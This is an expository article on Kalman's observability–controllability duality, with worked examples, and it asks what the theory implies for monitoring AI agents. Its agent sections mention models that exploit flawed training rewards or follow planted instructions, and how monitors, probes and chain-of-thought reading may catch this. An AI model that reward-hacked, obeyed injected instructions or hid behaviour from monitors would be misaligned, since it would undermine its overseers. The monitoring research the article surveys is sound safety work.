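# Observability and controllability as dual properties, and what the duality implies for monitoring AI agents

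## States, inputs and outputs

Observability and controllability are properties of dynamical systems, which change over time under some rule. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs can work out its internal state. It is controllable if someone who chooses its inputs can drive that state to any value. In 1960, Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defined both properties and related them through what he called the Principle of Duality. Under this principle, a linear system is observable exactly when a second system, built by transposing the first system's matrices, is controllable.

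Kalman took Claude Shannon's theory of information as his model because its laws hold for any communication equipment, and he wanted laws of control that were equally general. One question he hoped to answer was what kind of information, and how much, a given type of control requires. Anyone who supervises a machine through a limited set of readings faces a version of that question.

An input is a quantity that acts on the system from outside, and an output is a quantity that someone outside can measure. In Kalman's example of a car, the inputs are the accelerator and the steering wheel, and the outputs are the speed on the speedometer or the position as seen by eye. For a chemical reactor, the inputs are material and heat, and the outputs include the temperature and colour of the product. The outputs depend on the instruments as much as on the machine. Adding a sensor to the reactor leaves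 the chemistry unchanged but gives the system another output, which may make it observable when it was not before.

Kalman defined the state as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify now to predict how the system will behave from now on, or, more briefly, "the minimal 'record' of the past history needed to predict the future behaviour". A photograph of a car shows its position, but predicting where it will be a second later also requires its velocity. For a simple enough car, position and velocity are sufficient, however the car came to be there. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, a set of MIT course notes by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes state variables as the memory variables of a system, so the quickest way to find them is often to look for whatever the system stores.

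The prediction also needs the future inputs, since we can't tell from the past what the driver will do next with the pedal. "Behaviour" has to include what happens inside the system as well as its outputs. If it meant only the outputs, a variable that never affected any output would by definition not be part of the state, and every system would be trivially observable.

### Linear time-invariant systems

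Time can run continuously or in steps. In steps, the general description of a system is a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), t)

Here x is the state, u the input and y the output, each of them a list of numbers. The function f gives the next state and g gives the present output. A University of Waterloo textbook chapter points out that this structure, a memory plus a part that computes without memory, suits electromechanical devices, digital computers and software processes alike. So it is not much of a restriction to say that something has a state. The restrictions come with the special case in which Kalman proved his results, the linear time-invariant (LTI) system:

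x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

A, B and C are constant matrices, that is, fixed rectangular tables of numbers. If the state has n numbers, the input m and the output p, then A has n rows and n columns, B has n rows and m columns, and C has p rows and n columns. Many textbooks add a term Du(t) to the second equation, for inputs that affect the reading directly. An observer who knows the inputs can subtract that term, so questions of observability lose nothing without it. (Readers who turn to the 1960 paper will meet other letters; Kalman's B is the output matrix.)

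Dahleh and colleagues work through the example of a mass on a spring, with force as the input and position as the output. With no spring, a mass of one and unit time steps, their method for converting continuous time to discrete time gives a cart on a frictionless track. The new position is the old position plus the velocity, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the force. The state is the pair (position, velocity). A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, 1), and C is the row (1, 0), because the only sensor measures position. If a cart at position 10 with velocity 2 receives a push of 1, it moves to the state (12, 3), and the sensor then reads 12.

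Linearity means that effects scale and add. Doubling both the starting state and the inputs doubles every output, and adding the starting states and inputs of two separate runs adds their outputs. This excludes squares and products of state variables, as well as thresholds, switches and limits. An accelerator, for example, stops having a proportional effect once it reaches the floor. IEEE's *Linear systems* acknowledges that few physical processes are strictly linear over their full range, but a linear model is accurate near an operating point. The usual example is a pendulum, whose equation contains the sine of its angle. Engineers replace the sine with the angle itself. The error is under 0.2% at 0.1 radians, but at 1.5 radians, when the pendulum is almost horizontal, the angle overstates the sine by about half.

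Time-invariance means that the rule does not change, so an experiment gives the same result today and next week if it starts from the same state with the same inputs. A rocket burning fuel is not time-invariant, because the same thrust moves it further as it gets lighter. Linearity and time-invariance are independent. In continuous-time examples from Dahleh and colleagues, a variable x that grows at the rate tx, where t is time, follows a linear rule that changes, while one that grows at the rate x² follows a fixed nonlinear rule. When a nonlinear system with a fixed rule is approximated near an operating point that moves along a path, the resulting linear system may have matrices that vary with time.

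### The algebra

The theorem needs a handful of terms from linear algebra, and the cart can illustrate all of them.

The *null space* of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. The null space of C consists of all states with position zero and any velocity, such as (0, 3). Two states give the same sensor reading exactly when their difference is in the null space. For example, (10, 2) and (10, 5) differ by (0, 3), so both give the reading 10.

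The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. Counting columns gives the same number. C has rank 1 and A has rank 2. The rank plus the dimension of the null space equals the number of columns (for C, 1 + 1 = 2). A matrix with n columns therefore has rank n exactly when its null space contains only the zero vector, and in that case multiplying two different vectors by the matrix never gives the same result. Most tests in control theory check whether some matrix has rank n.

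The *transpose* of a matrix is the matrix whose columns are the original's rows. The transpose of A, written Aᵀ, has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Transposing preserves rank and reverses the order of a product, so (MN)ᵀ = NᵀMᵀ.

An *eigenvalue* of A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. With no input, a state that starts at v is multiplied by λ at every step, so it shrinks toward zero if λ is less than 1 in magnitude and grows without limit if λ is greater than 1 in magnitude. For the cart, A maps (5, 0) to itself because a cart at rest stays where it is, so 1 is an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which correspond to oscillation. A and Aᵀ always have the same eigenvalues.

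A *covector*, which Kalman also calls a costate, is a linear rule that assigns one number to each state. "Read off the position" is a covector, and so is "add the position to the velocity". On paper a state is a column of numbers and a covector is a row. Transposing turns one into the other, but Kalman warns against treating them as the same kind of thing, because the correspondence depends on the choice of coordinates. Measuring the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres makes the position entry in the state a hundred times larger and the matching entry in the covector "position in metres" a hundred times smaller. Covectors also have a kind of dynamics. Multiplying the row C by A gives (1, 1), or "position plus velocity", which, applied to the current state, gives the sensor's reading one step from now if nobody pushes the cart.

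### Agents and the means of watching them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. A chatbot only shows that text to a person, whereas an *AI agent* also uses it to take actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a loop in which surrounding software parses the model's output into actions, tools such as a command line or a browser execute them, and the results return to the model as new input. *Agentic Software* (2026) expresses this loop in symbols: the model chooses an action based on the system state and its memory, and executing that action produces the next state. This looks much like x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t), although what belongs in an agent's state is disputed.

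*Activations* are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out as it works towards an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models which exploit a flaw in their training rewards, or follow instructions planted in their input, often say so in their chain of thought, so reading it could catch misbehaviour that their actions alone would not reveal.

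A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads some property off the activations. A *steering vector* is a vector added to the activations to change what the model does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to compute one, which is to take the average difference between the activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that show its opposite. The same direction can serve as both a probe and a steering vector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real use and once as a test, then uses it as a probe and, after rescaling, as a steering vector.

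A *monitor* is a person or program that uses an agent's outputs, logs or activations to infer what the agent is doing or about to do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to determine from the chain of thought whether the model is taking dangerous actions. The paper treats whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning as a separate question.

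### "Observability" in software

People who run agents mostly use the word observability in its software operations sense. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines it as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. Programs make this possible by emitting three kinds of data, which OpenTelemetry provides tools to collect. Logs are timestamped messages. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. Traces record the path of a request through the services that handle it.

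Software engineers deliberately borrowed the term "observability" from control theory. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026), in *Observability Engineering*, still begin with its mathematical origins. An earlier version of their opening chapter, O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, credits Kalman and then redefines observability as a measure of how well people can understand and explain any state a system gets into, however novel, without shipping new code. The chapter acknowledges that this definition has little to do with equations or formal proofs, and that its authors sell observability tools.

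Some engineers think the original definition is useless for software. Shkuro's *Mastering Distributed Tracing* reports that Bryan Cantrill, a co-creator of the debugging tool DTrace, argued in 2018 that software is too complex for anyone ever to know its complete internal state, so a yes-or-no test will always return no. He preferred to call a system more observable when a human can ask and answer more questions about it. Cantrill is probably right about the complete state of a large web service. But control theory can still be useful there, because one can also ask whether the outputs determine a single quantity of interest, and that question can have a definite answer even when the complete state can't be known.

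The essay *Observations on Observability*, on Hacklines, argues that logs, metrics and traces offer "visibility" at most, whereas observability in control theory depends on the rank of a particular matrix and has controllability as its dual. The objection is fair, and the difference matters most when someone applies a conclusion about one sense of the word to the other. A Splunk blog post introduces controllability as the dual of observability, then advises that operators should be able to fix what they see going wrong. That is good advice, but it does not follow from duality. The duality theorem relates one system to a different system, and it applies only where there are matrices to transpose. A company that records every log line its agents produce has observability in the software sense, but no theorem follows from that about what else it can infer or control.

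An AI agent's inputs are prompts and tool results, and its outputs are text and tool calls. Its monitors want to know about something inside it that they cannot observe directly. Researchers even read and steer activations with linear tools. But a language model is not a linear system, and nobody has written down three constant matrices that describe an agent at work, so it is unclear whether a theorem about such matrices tells us anything about monitoring agents.

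## Observability and controllability defined and tested

A linear time-invariant system is *observable* if someone who knows the matrices A, B and C can determine its initial state x(0) from its inputs and outputs over some finite time. Finding the matrices from data is a separate problem, known as system identification.

A system is observable if two different initial states never produce the same outputs under the same inputs. In a linear system, subtracting one run from another with the same inputs cancels the inputs and leaves the output that the difference between the initial states would produce with zero input. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, calls a state unobservable if, with zero input, the output is zero from then on. Two initial states are therefore indistinguishable exactly when their difference is unobservable. Sums and multiples of unobservable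 states are also unobservable, so they form a subspace, the *unobservable subspace*. The system is observable exactly when this subspace contains only the zero state.

An observer can distinguish a state outside the unobservable subspace from zero, but can't necessarily determine what the state is. Suppose the frictionless cart has a speedometer and no position sensor. At position 10 with velocity 2, it gives the readings 2, 2, 2, which show that the cart is moving but not where it is. Calling this state "observable" would therefore be misleading. Kalman's 1960 paper avoids the problem by applying the word to covectors, which are linear functions of the state. With a speedometer, the covector that gives the velocity is observable, but the one that gives the position is not.

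### The rank test for observability

The test comes from writing out the first few outputs in terms of the initial state:

y(0) = Cx(0)

y(1) = CAx(0) + CBu(0)

y(2) = CA²x(0) + CABu(0) + CBu(1)

The observer knows every term that contains a u and can subtract it. Writing ỹ(t) for what is left of y(t) gives ỹ(t) = CAᵗx(0). Stacking the first n of these equations gives one larger equation, in which the *observability matrix* O multiplies the unknown state:

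(ỹ(0), ỹ(1), ..., ỹ(n−1)) = Ox(0), where O consists of C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ stacked on top of one another

With p sensors, O has pn rows and n columns. Antsaklis and Michel's *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter, notes that this equation always has a solution, because some actual initial state produced the readings. The solution is unique exactly when the null space of O contains only the zero vector, or equivalently, when O has rank n. The rank test is therefore that **the system is observable if and only if the rank of O is n**. When the rank is lower, the null space of O is the unobservable subspace, and adding any nonzero vector in it to one solution gives another state that fits the readings equally well.

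The matrix B does not appear in the observability test. Applying an input to a linear system doesn't help an observer who knows the model, because the observer can calculate in advance what the input will add to the readings.

It may seem arbitrary to stop after n readings. The reason is the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which states that every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, the polynomial equation whose roots are the eigenvalues. It follows that Aⁿ is a sum of multiples of the lower powers I, A, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The cart's matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), has the eigenvalue 1 twice, so its characteristic equation is λ² − 2λ + 1 = 0. The theorem then gives A² = 2A − I, and multiplying by C gives

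ỹ(2) = 2ỹ(1) − ỹ(0)

If a cart coasts from position 10 with velocity 2, its first two position readings are 10 and 12, and the observer can calculate from them that the third will be 14. The observer can calculate every later reading the same way, so if the first n readings don't determine the state, more readings won't either.

Kalman reached the same conclusion in 1960 by a more elementary route. Once one row in the sequence C, CA, CA², ... is a linear combination of the earlier rows, all the later ones are too. The rank therefore rises with each reading until it reaches its maximum. With a single sensor, each reading adds at most one to the rank, so an observable system needs exactly n readings. With several sensors, fewer readings may be enough.

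Known inputs add one step, which is subtracting their effect from the readings. Suppose the same cart receives a push of 1 at the start and none afterwards. The position readings are now 10, 12 and 15. The push changes the velocity first and the position one step later, so it first affects the third reading, which it raises by CAB = 1. Subtracting that 1 leaves 10, 12 and 14, as before. The initial position is the first number, and the initial velocity is the second minus the first.

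### The rank test for controllability

A linear time-invariant system is *controllable* if, for any two states, some input drives it from the first to the second in finite time. Running the state equation for n steps and moving the term with x(0) to the left gives

x(n) − Aⁿx(0) = Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + ... + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0)

The right-hand side is the *controllability matrix* [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] multiplied by the list of inputs, latest first. This time the unknowns are the inputs, and the equation must have a solution, not necessarily a unique one, for every vector on the left. It does exactly when the columns of the matrix span the whole state space, so **the system is controllable if and only if [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n**. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the columns of AⁿB already lie in that matrix's column span, so a transfer that is impossible in n steps is impossible in any number. Transposing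 every matrix turns the observability and controllability rank tests into each other, which is the basis of the duality theorem.

Suppose the cart starts at position 10 with velocity 2 and must be stopped at position zero in two steps. Without any pushes, its position and velocity would be (14, 2) after two steps, so the pushes must contribute (−14, −2). This gives two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is a push of −14 followed by a push of 12. The first takes the cart to (12, −12) and the second to (0, 0).

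Controllability is a weaker property than the everyday word suggests. A controllable system can be brought to any state, but not necessarily along a chosen path, and it may be unable to stay there. Antsaklis and Michel's condition for staying at a state x is that some constant input u satisfies x = Ax + Bu. The cart can pass through position 5 at velocity 3, but it can stay at position 5 only if its velocity is zero.

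The definition also doesn't limit the size of the inputs. Kalman considered inputs that can't exceed 1 in magnitude. The parts of a controllable system whose eigenvalues are at most 1 in magnitude can still reach zero from anywhere, given enough time. For example, weak pushes will eventually bring the cart to rest. The parts whose eigenvalues are larger than 1 in magnitude can be brought to zero only from a bounded region. With x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), for example, a starting value of 3 becomes at least 5 after one step and at least 9 after two, whatever the permitted inputs.

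The rank condition predates the concept of controllability. According to Kalman's 1968 lectures, Gamkrelidze, who studied how to steer a system in the least time, called a single-input system "nondegenerate" in 1957 if it met the same condition. He used the condition to exclude awkward cases. Kalman arrived at it through dead-beat control, a practical scheme that brings a system's error to exactly zero in a finite number of steps. He first asked when such a scheme exists, then defined the answer as a property of the system itself.

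### Four versions of the cart

The cart's matrix A stays the same throughout the following table. Only the sensor or the input changes.

| Sensor or input | Matrix | Observability or controllability matrix | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure position | C = (1, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | observable |
| Measure velocity | C = (0, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | not observable |
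| Push on velocity | B = column (0, 1) | columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | controllable |
| Push on position | B = column (1, 0) | columns (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | not controllable |

A position sensor reveals the velocity because velocity changes the position, and two readings are enough to measure the change. Position has no effect on velocity, so a speedometer alone doesn't reveal where the cart is. With only the speedometer, the unobservable subspace consists of all states (c, 0), in which the cart is at rest at some point on the track. Someone can add up the speedometer readings to find how far the cart has travelled but can't tell where it started.

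An input that acts on velocity is an ordinary force, and the velocity then carries the cart to a new position. An input that acts directly on position slides the cart along the track without changing its velocity. Antsaklis and Michel use this second case as an example of an uncontrollable system. If the cart starts at rest at position zero, it can reach only states of the form (c, 0), where c is its position and 0 is its velocity.

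In a chain of effects, a single sensor at the end can be enough to observe the system, and a single input at the start can be enough to control it.

### Which mode is hidden or out of reach

When the rank is too low, the eigenvalue test can show how the missing part behaves over time by examining the system's modes one at a time. A *mode* is the pattern of behaviour that belongs to one eigenvalue λ, in which a state along the eigenvector v is multiplied by λ at every step. Lund University's *2019 Linear System Lecture 3* (2019) calls this the PBH test, after Popov, Belevitch and Hautus.

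The observability test stacks the matrix λI − A on top of C. The system is observable if and only if the stacked matrix has rank n for every eigenvalue λ of A. If the rank is less than n for some λ, then A has an eigenvector v with Av = λv and Cv = 0, so every sensor reads zero when the system is in state v.

To prove this, first suppose that v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ and that Cv = 0. Then CAᵗv = λᵗCv = 0 at every step t, so v is unobservable. Conversely, suppose the unobservable subspace contains a nonzero state. Multiplying an unobservable state by A only removes the first of its zero readings, so the result is also unobservable. A therefore maps the unobservable subspace into itself, which means the subspace contains an eigenvector of A, possibly with complex entries, and the sensors read zero on that eigenvector.

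For controllability, one puts λI − A and B side by side and again requires rank n at every eigenvalue. Here failure means that there is a nonzero covector w with wA = λw and wB = 0. Multiplying the state equation by w then gives

wx(t+1) = λwx(t)

The inputs have disappeared from the equation. The quantity wx follows its own course whatever anyone does. Kalman credits this criterion to W. Hahn.

For the cart with a speedometer, the hidden eigenvector is (1, 0) and its eigenvalue is 1, so uncertainty about the position neither grows nor shrinks. For the cart that someone can only slide along, the covector out of reach is the one that reads off the velocity. Its eigenvalue is also 1, so the cart keeps its original speed forever.

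Antsaklis and Michel set an exercise about a satellite in a circular orbit, with one thruster that points along the radius and another that points along the direction of travel. The state consists of the small deviations in radius and angle and their rates of change. If the radial thruster fails, the controllability matrix still has rank 4, so the satellite remains controllable. If the tangential thruster fails, the rank drops to 3, because a radial force cannot change the deviation in angular momentum. The satellite is observable from measurements of the angle alone, but not from the radius alone, because rotating the whole orbit about the planet leaves every radius reading the same.

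*Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) gives an earlier version of the eigenvalue test for systems whose eigenvalues are all different. It uses coordinates that make A diagonal, so each coordinate is one mode and evolves independently of the others. A row of zeros in the input matrix then means that no input affects the corresponding mode, and a column of zeros in the output matrix means that no sensor detects the corresponding mode.

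Repeated eigenvalues cause trouble of their own. One of Gilbert's examples has two identical systems that receive the same input. In discrete time it could be a pair of tanks whose temperatures, measured relative to the room, obey

x₁(t+1) = ½x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = ½x₂(t) + u(t)

Each tank is controllable alone, but the two together are not, because the difference x₁ − x₂ halves at every step whatever the common heater does. If the only sensor reports the sum of the two temperatures, the difference is also unobservable. No single sensor could make the system observable, even if it weighted the tanks differently. For any weights, some nonzero pair of temperatures cancels in the reading, and because both temperatures decay at the same rate, their contributions still cancel at every later step.

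Sampling can create this problem in a system that didn't have it. Suppose someone photographs a frictionless pendulum exactly once per full swing, there and back. Every photograph shows the same position, so no number of them is enough to determine the speed. Viewed at these moments, the pendulum has A = I, with the eigenvalue 1 twice. Kalman showed that, with a single control signal that changes only at the sampling times, controllability is lost only if two eigenvalues of the continuous-time system have equal real parts and imaginary parts that differ by a whole multiple of 2π divided by the sampling period. Anyone who checks a system at regular intervals runs a similar risk if something inside it repeats in step with the checks.

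Gilbert mainly studied how connecting systems affects their controllability and observability, but he also warned of "hidden instabilities". A mode that no input affects or no sensor detects has no effect on how outputs respond to inputs. If its eigenvalue makes it grow, though, it eventually damages the machine or becomes so large that the linear model fails. Experiments from outside won't reveal the danger in time, because the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a system that is both observable and controllable, as Kalman showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963).

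### Reachability and constructibility

Several related properties have similar names, and authors don't always use them the same way. A state is *reachable* if some input drives the system to it from zero. Many authors, including Kalman, call a state "controllable" if some input drives the system from it to zero. If every state is reachable, some input drives the system from any state to any other, so "controllable" as defined above means the same as "completely reachable".

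Driving a system to the zero state can be much easier than driving it from zero to other states. Antsaklis and Michel give the example x(t+1) = 0. Every state goes to zero in one step, so the system is controllable in the weaker sense, although the input has no effect on it. The two properties coincide when A is invertible, meaning that the present state and input determine the previous state. They always coincide for continuous-time linear systems and for discrete-time systems obtained by sampling them. They can differ for a system that erases information, as computers often do.

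Observability is the ability to work out the state at a given moment from the readings that follow it. *Constructibility* is the ability to work out the present state from present and past inputs and outputs. Using a log to find out what condition a machine is in now therefore depends on constructibility, which Antsaklis and Michel consider the more useful property in applications. What Kalman called observability in 1960 was closer to constructibility. In a footnote to his 1968 lectures, he explained that he had since changed the names because the new ones seemed more natural.

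An observable system is always constructible, because the observer can determine an earlier state from the readings that followed it and then run the model forward to the present. The converse requires A to be invertible. Antsaklis and Michel give a counterexample with two state variables. The sensor reads only the first. At each step, the second variable takes the first's old value and the first becomes zero. The present value of the second variable never appears in any future reading, so the system is not observable. But it equals the previous reading, so an observer with a log of past readings can determine it.

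Kalman's 1960 paper also gives a procedure, called an observer, for tracking the current state as readings come in. The observer runs a copy of the system's equations, starting from any guess, and compares each reading with the one the copy predicts. It then corrects the copy by adding fixed multiples of the discrepancy to the copy's next state. With the right multiples, the copy matches a noiseless observable system exactly after at most n readings. For the cart with a position sensor, the observer adds twice the discrepancy to the copy's next position and the discrepancy itself to its next velocity.

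Suppose the cart starts at (10, 2) and coasts, and the first guess is (0, 0). The first reading is 10, but the copy predicts 0, so the next estimate is (20, 10), while the true state is (12, 2). The second reading is 12, but the copy predicts 20. The discrepancy of −8 changes the copy's next state from (30, 10) to (14, 2), which matches the true state. The procedure works only because the observer's copy has the same A, B and C as the real cart.

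### Detectability and stabilizability

Engineers can often tolerate a hidden mode if it fades. A system is *detectable* if every mode that cannot be observed dies out by itself, and *stabilizable* if every mode that cannot be controlled does. The eigenvalue tests for these properties use the same rank conditions as before, but only at eigenvalues of magnitude 1 or more, since modes with smaller eigenvalues shrink to zero on their own.

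The two tanks meet both conditions. A sensor that reads the sum of their temperatures can't detect the difference between them, and the common heater can't change it. But the difference halves at every step, so an observer who assumes that the tanks are equally warm will soon be almost right. After ten steps the difference is about a thousandth of its original size.

The cart with a speedometer is not detectable, because its hidden mode has eigenvalue exactly 1. The cart that someone can only slide along is not stabilizable, because the mode they can't affect also has eigenvalue 1. Friction makes this second system stabilizable. If the cart loses half its velocity at every step, the matrix A has rows (1, 1) and (0, ½). Someone who can only slide the cart still can't affect its velocity, but the velocity now fades on its own. The cart with a speedometer is still not detectable, because its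 starting position remains unknown and the hidden mode still has eigenvalue 1.

For a supervisor, detectability is often the more sensible requirement. It allows uncertainty about the system's state as long as the uncertainty shrinks, and it rules out hidden modes that persist or grow. But it doesn't guarantee exact knowledge of the state by a fixed time. An observer of an observable system can know the state exactly after n noiseless readings, whereas if the system is merely detectable, the error only tends to zero, at a rate that the hidden modes set and the observer can't change.

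### Why yes-or-no answers mislead

Almost every linear system passes the rank tests. If the cart has a sensor that reads a mixture of position and velocity, C = (a, b), the observability matrix has rows (a, b) and (a, a + b), and its determinant is a². The system is therefore observable unless a is zero, which has probability zero if a and b are picked at random from a continuous range. Kalman recalls that in 1957 he tried to prove that controllability is almost always complete instead of assuming it. He later called this a serious conceptual error, although the claim is true after a small technical correction.

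Some systems fail the test exactly, usually for a structural reason, such as a speedometer reading that doesn't depend on position or identical tanks that cool at the same rate. But passing the test is weak evidence that anyone can determine the state in practice. Suppose the speedometer reading depends very slightly on position, so that C = (0.001, 1). The rank is now 2, so the cart is formally observable. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, the estimate of the initial position from two readings has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 million units.

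*Gramians* replace the yes or no with a degree. The observability Gramian over N readings is the matrix

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + ... + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹CᵀCAᴺ⁻¹

With zero input, an initial state x produces readings whose squares add up to xᵀWx. This sum is large for state directions that strongly affect the outputs, small for those that weakly affect them, and zero for unobservable ones. When N is at least n, the system is observable exactly when W is invertible, so the Gramian gives the same result as the rank test and also measures how strongly each direction affects the outputs, which the rank test does not.

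For the cart with two position readings, the rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the Gramian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The Gramian's diagonal entries are the sums of squared readings produced by one unit of position or velocity alone. Position affects both readings, so its entry is 1 + 1 = 2, while velocity affects only the second, so its entry is 1. The direction hardest to observe combines position and velocity. For example, the state (1, −1.6), in which the cart is moving back towards zero, gives readings of 1 and −0.6, which are small relative to the size of the state.

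The Gramian also determines how errors in the readings affect the estimate. Stanford University's *Observability and state estimation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, describes the usual set-up, in which a sensor error v(t) is added to each reading. A related set of slides from Stanford University chooses the initial state whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones, in the sense that the squared discrepancies have the smallest sum. In the notation used here, the estimate is

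x̂(0) = W⁻¹(Cᵀỹ(0) + AᵀCᵀỹ(1) + ... + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹Cᵀỹ(N−1))

If the errors in the readings are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the estimate's errors have covariance matrix W⁻¹. For the cart, W⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The diagonal entries are the error variances, 1 for the initial position and 2 for the initial velocity.

Direct calculation confirms this. The position estimate is the first reading, so its error is v(0), with variance 1. The velocity estimate is the second reading minus the first, so its error is v(1) − v(0). Since v(0) and v(1) are independent, their variances add, giving 2. The −1 off the diagonal means that the two estimates tend to err in opposite directions, because an error that raises the first reading also raises the position estimate and lowers the velocity estimate.

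A third reading adds nothing to the rank, by the Cayley–Hamilton argument, but it improves the estimate when readings are noisy. The Gramian's rows become (3, 3) and (3, 5), and the variances fall to 5/6 for position and 1/2 for velocity. After ten readings they are about 0.35 and 0.012. The rule that n readings are enough therefore holds only when the readings are noise-free.

More readings don't always improve an estimate much. If x(t+1) = ½x(t) and a sensor reads x directly, the Gramian is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds 4/3. The variance of the estimate of x(0) can't fall below 3/4 however long the observer waits, because each new reading adds less information about x(0) as the state shrinks.

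The controllability Gramian over N steps measures the effort of steering:

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + ... + Aᴺ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹

When this matrix is invertible, the smallest sum of squared inputs that can take the system from zero to x in N steps is xᵀW⁻¹x. The pushes of −14 and 12 that stopped the cart earlier have squares that sum to 340. With three steps instead of two, pushes of about −7.7, −0.7 and 6.3 also stop it, and their squares sum to about 99. The rank test gives the same result in both cases.

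The contrast is starker in continuous time, because a controllable system can in principle reach any state in an arbitrarily short time. The Gramian that Antsaklis and Michel calculate implies that moving the continuous-time cart one unit in time T, starting and ending at rest, takes an energy of at least 12/T³, where energy means the squared force added up over time. Halving the time multiplies this minimum by eight. Similarly, a position sensor makes the state observable over any interval, however short, but Antsaklis and Michel warn that the calculation becomes numerically unreliable as the interval shrinks.

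A Gramian's entries depend on the units, so measuring position in centimetres instead of metres can change which direction looks weakest, though the rank stays the same. Calling a direction poorly observable therefore requires specifying how large an error in each quantity would matter. The figures above also assume that nothing disturbs the cart between readings, whereas the Stanford set-up allows for an unknown disturbance w(t) in the state equation. If random jolts keep changing the cart's velocity, old readings gradually become less useful for estimating where it is now, and the uncertainty about its present state settles at a level that further readings do not reduce.

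## The duality theorem and its proof

The *dual* of the system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) has the state equation

z(t+1) = Aᵀz(t) + Cᵀg(t)

and the output Bᵀz(t), where z is its state and g its input. If the original has m inputs and p outputs, the dual has p inputs and m outputs. The matrix C, which described the sensors, now describes how inputs enter, and B, which described the inputs, now describes the sensors. The duality theorem is that **(A, C) is observable if and only if (Aᵀ, Cᵀ) is controllable**.

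The proof starts from the controllability matrix of the dual, [Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, ..., (Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹Cᵀ]. Each block (Aᵀ)ᵗCᵀ is the transpose of CAᵗ, so the whole matrix is the transpose of the original system's observability matrix O. Transposing preserves rank, so if either matrix has rank n, so does the other. Taking the dual twice gives back the original system, so it is also true that (A, B) is controllable if and only if the dual is observable.

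The eigenvalue tests transpose in the same way. Each hidden mode of the original system corresponds to a mode of the dual that has the same eigenvalue and that no input affects, so a system is detectable if and only if its dual is stabilizable.

The four versions of the cart form two dual pairs. With a position sensor, C = (1, 0), and the dual's state equation is

z₁(t+1) = z₁(t) + g(t)

z₂(t+1) = z₁(t) + z₂(t)

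Here z₁ behaves like a velocity and z₂ like a position, so this is the ordinary pushed cart with its two coordinates swapped. With a speedometer, C = (0, 1) and g moves to the second equation, which gives the cart that someone can only slide along the track. Only the first pair passes the rank tests.

The ordinary cart, with a force as its input and a position sensor, is therefore its own dual apart from the swap. The numbers CAᵏB determine how a system's outputs respond to its inputs. When there is one input and one output, each of these numbers equals its own transpose, so the system and its dual respond identically. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) explain in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that two systems that respond identically differ only in their coordinates if both are controllable and observable. With several inputs or outputs, a system and its dual usually differ in more than their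 coordinates.

### Covectors as the dual state

The rank proof is complete, but it makes the theorem look like a coincidence of notation. Kalman's 1960 version explains the theorem by identifying the state of the dual system as a covector of the original system.

With no input, wx(t+1) = wAx(t), so the value of a covector w on the next state equals the value of wA on the current state. A therefore moves states forwards in time and covectors backwards. A covector written as a column p becomes Aᵀp when it moves back one step. Bernhard and Deschamps write the two rules as x(t+1) = Ax(t) and p(t) = Aᵀp(t+1), and note that the product p(t)ᵀx(t) is then constant.

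Sensors enter when an observer combines readings. Suppose the observer has N readings from one sensor, with the effect of known inputs already subtracted, and forms the weighted sum

h(0)ỹ(0) + h(1)ỹ(1) + ... + h(N−1)ỹ(N−1)

This sum is a linear function of the initial state, so it is the value of some covector at x(0). To find which one, start from the zero covector after the last reading and work back. At each step, move the covector back by one unit of time and add the contribution of that step's reading:

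p(t) = Aᵀp(t+1) + Cᵀh(t), with p(N) = 0

The weighted sum equals p(0)ᵀx(0). The rule for p is the state equation of the dual, run from time N to time 0 with the observer's weights as inputs. **The readings determine a covector's value on x(0) if and only if some input drives the dual from zero to that covector.** If the dual can reach every covector, the observer can determine every coordinate of x(0), so the system is observable.

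Kalman described the construction as replacing the transition matrix with its dual, interchanging the constraints on inputs and outputs, and reversing the direction of time. Time reversal does not appear in the rank proof because a time-invariant system has the same matrices at every step, so the order in which they are used does not matter.

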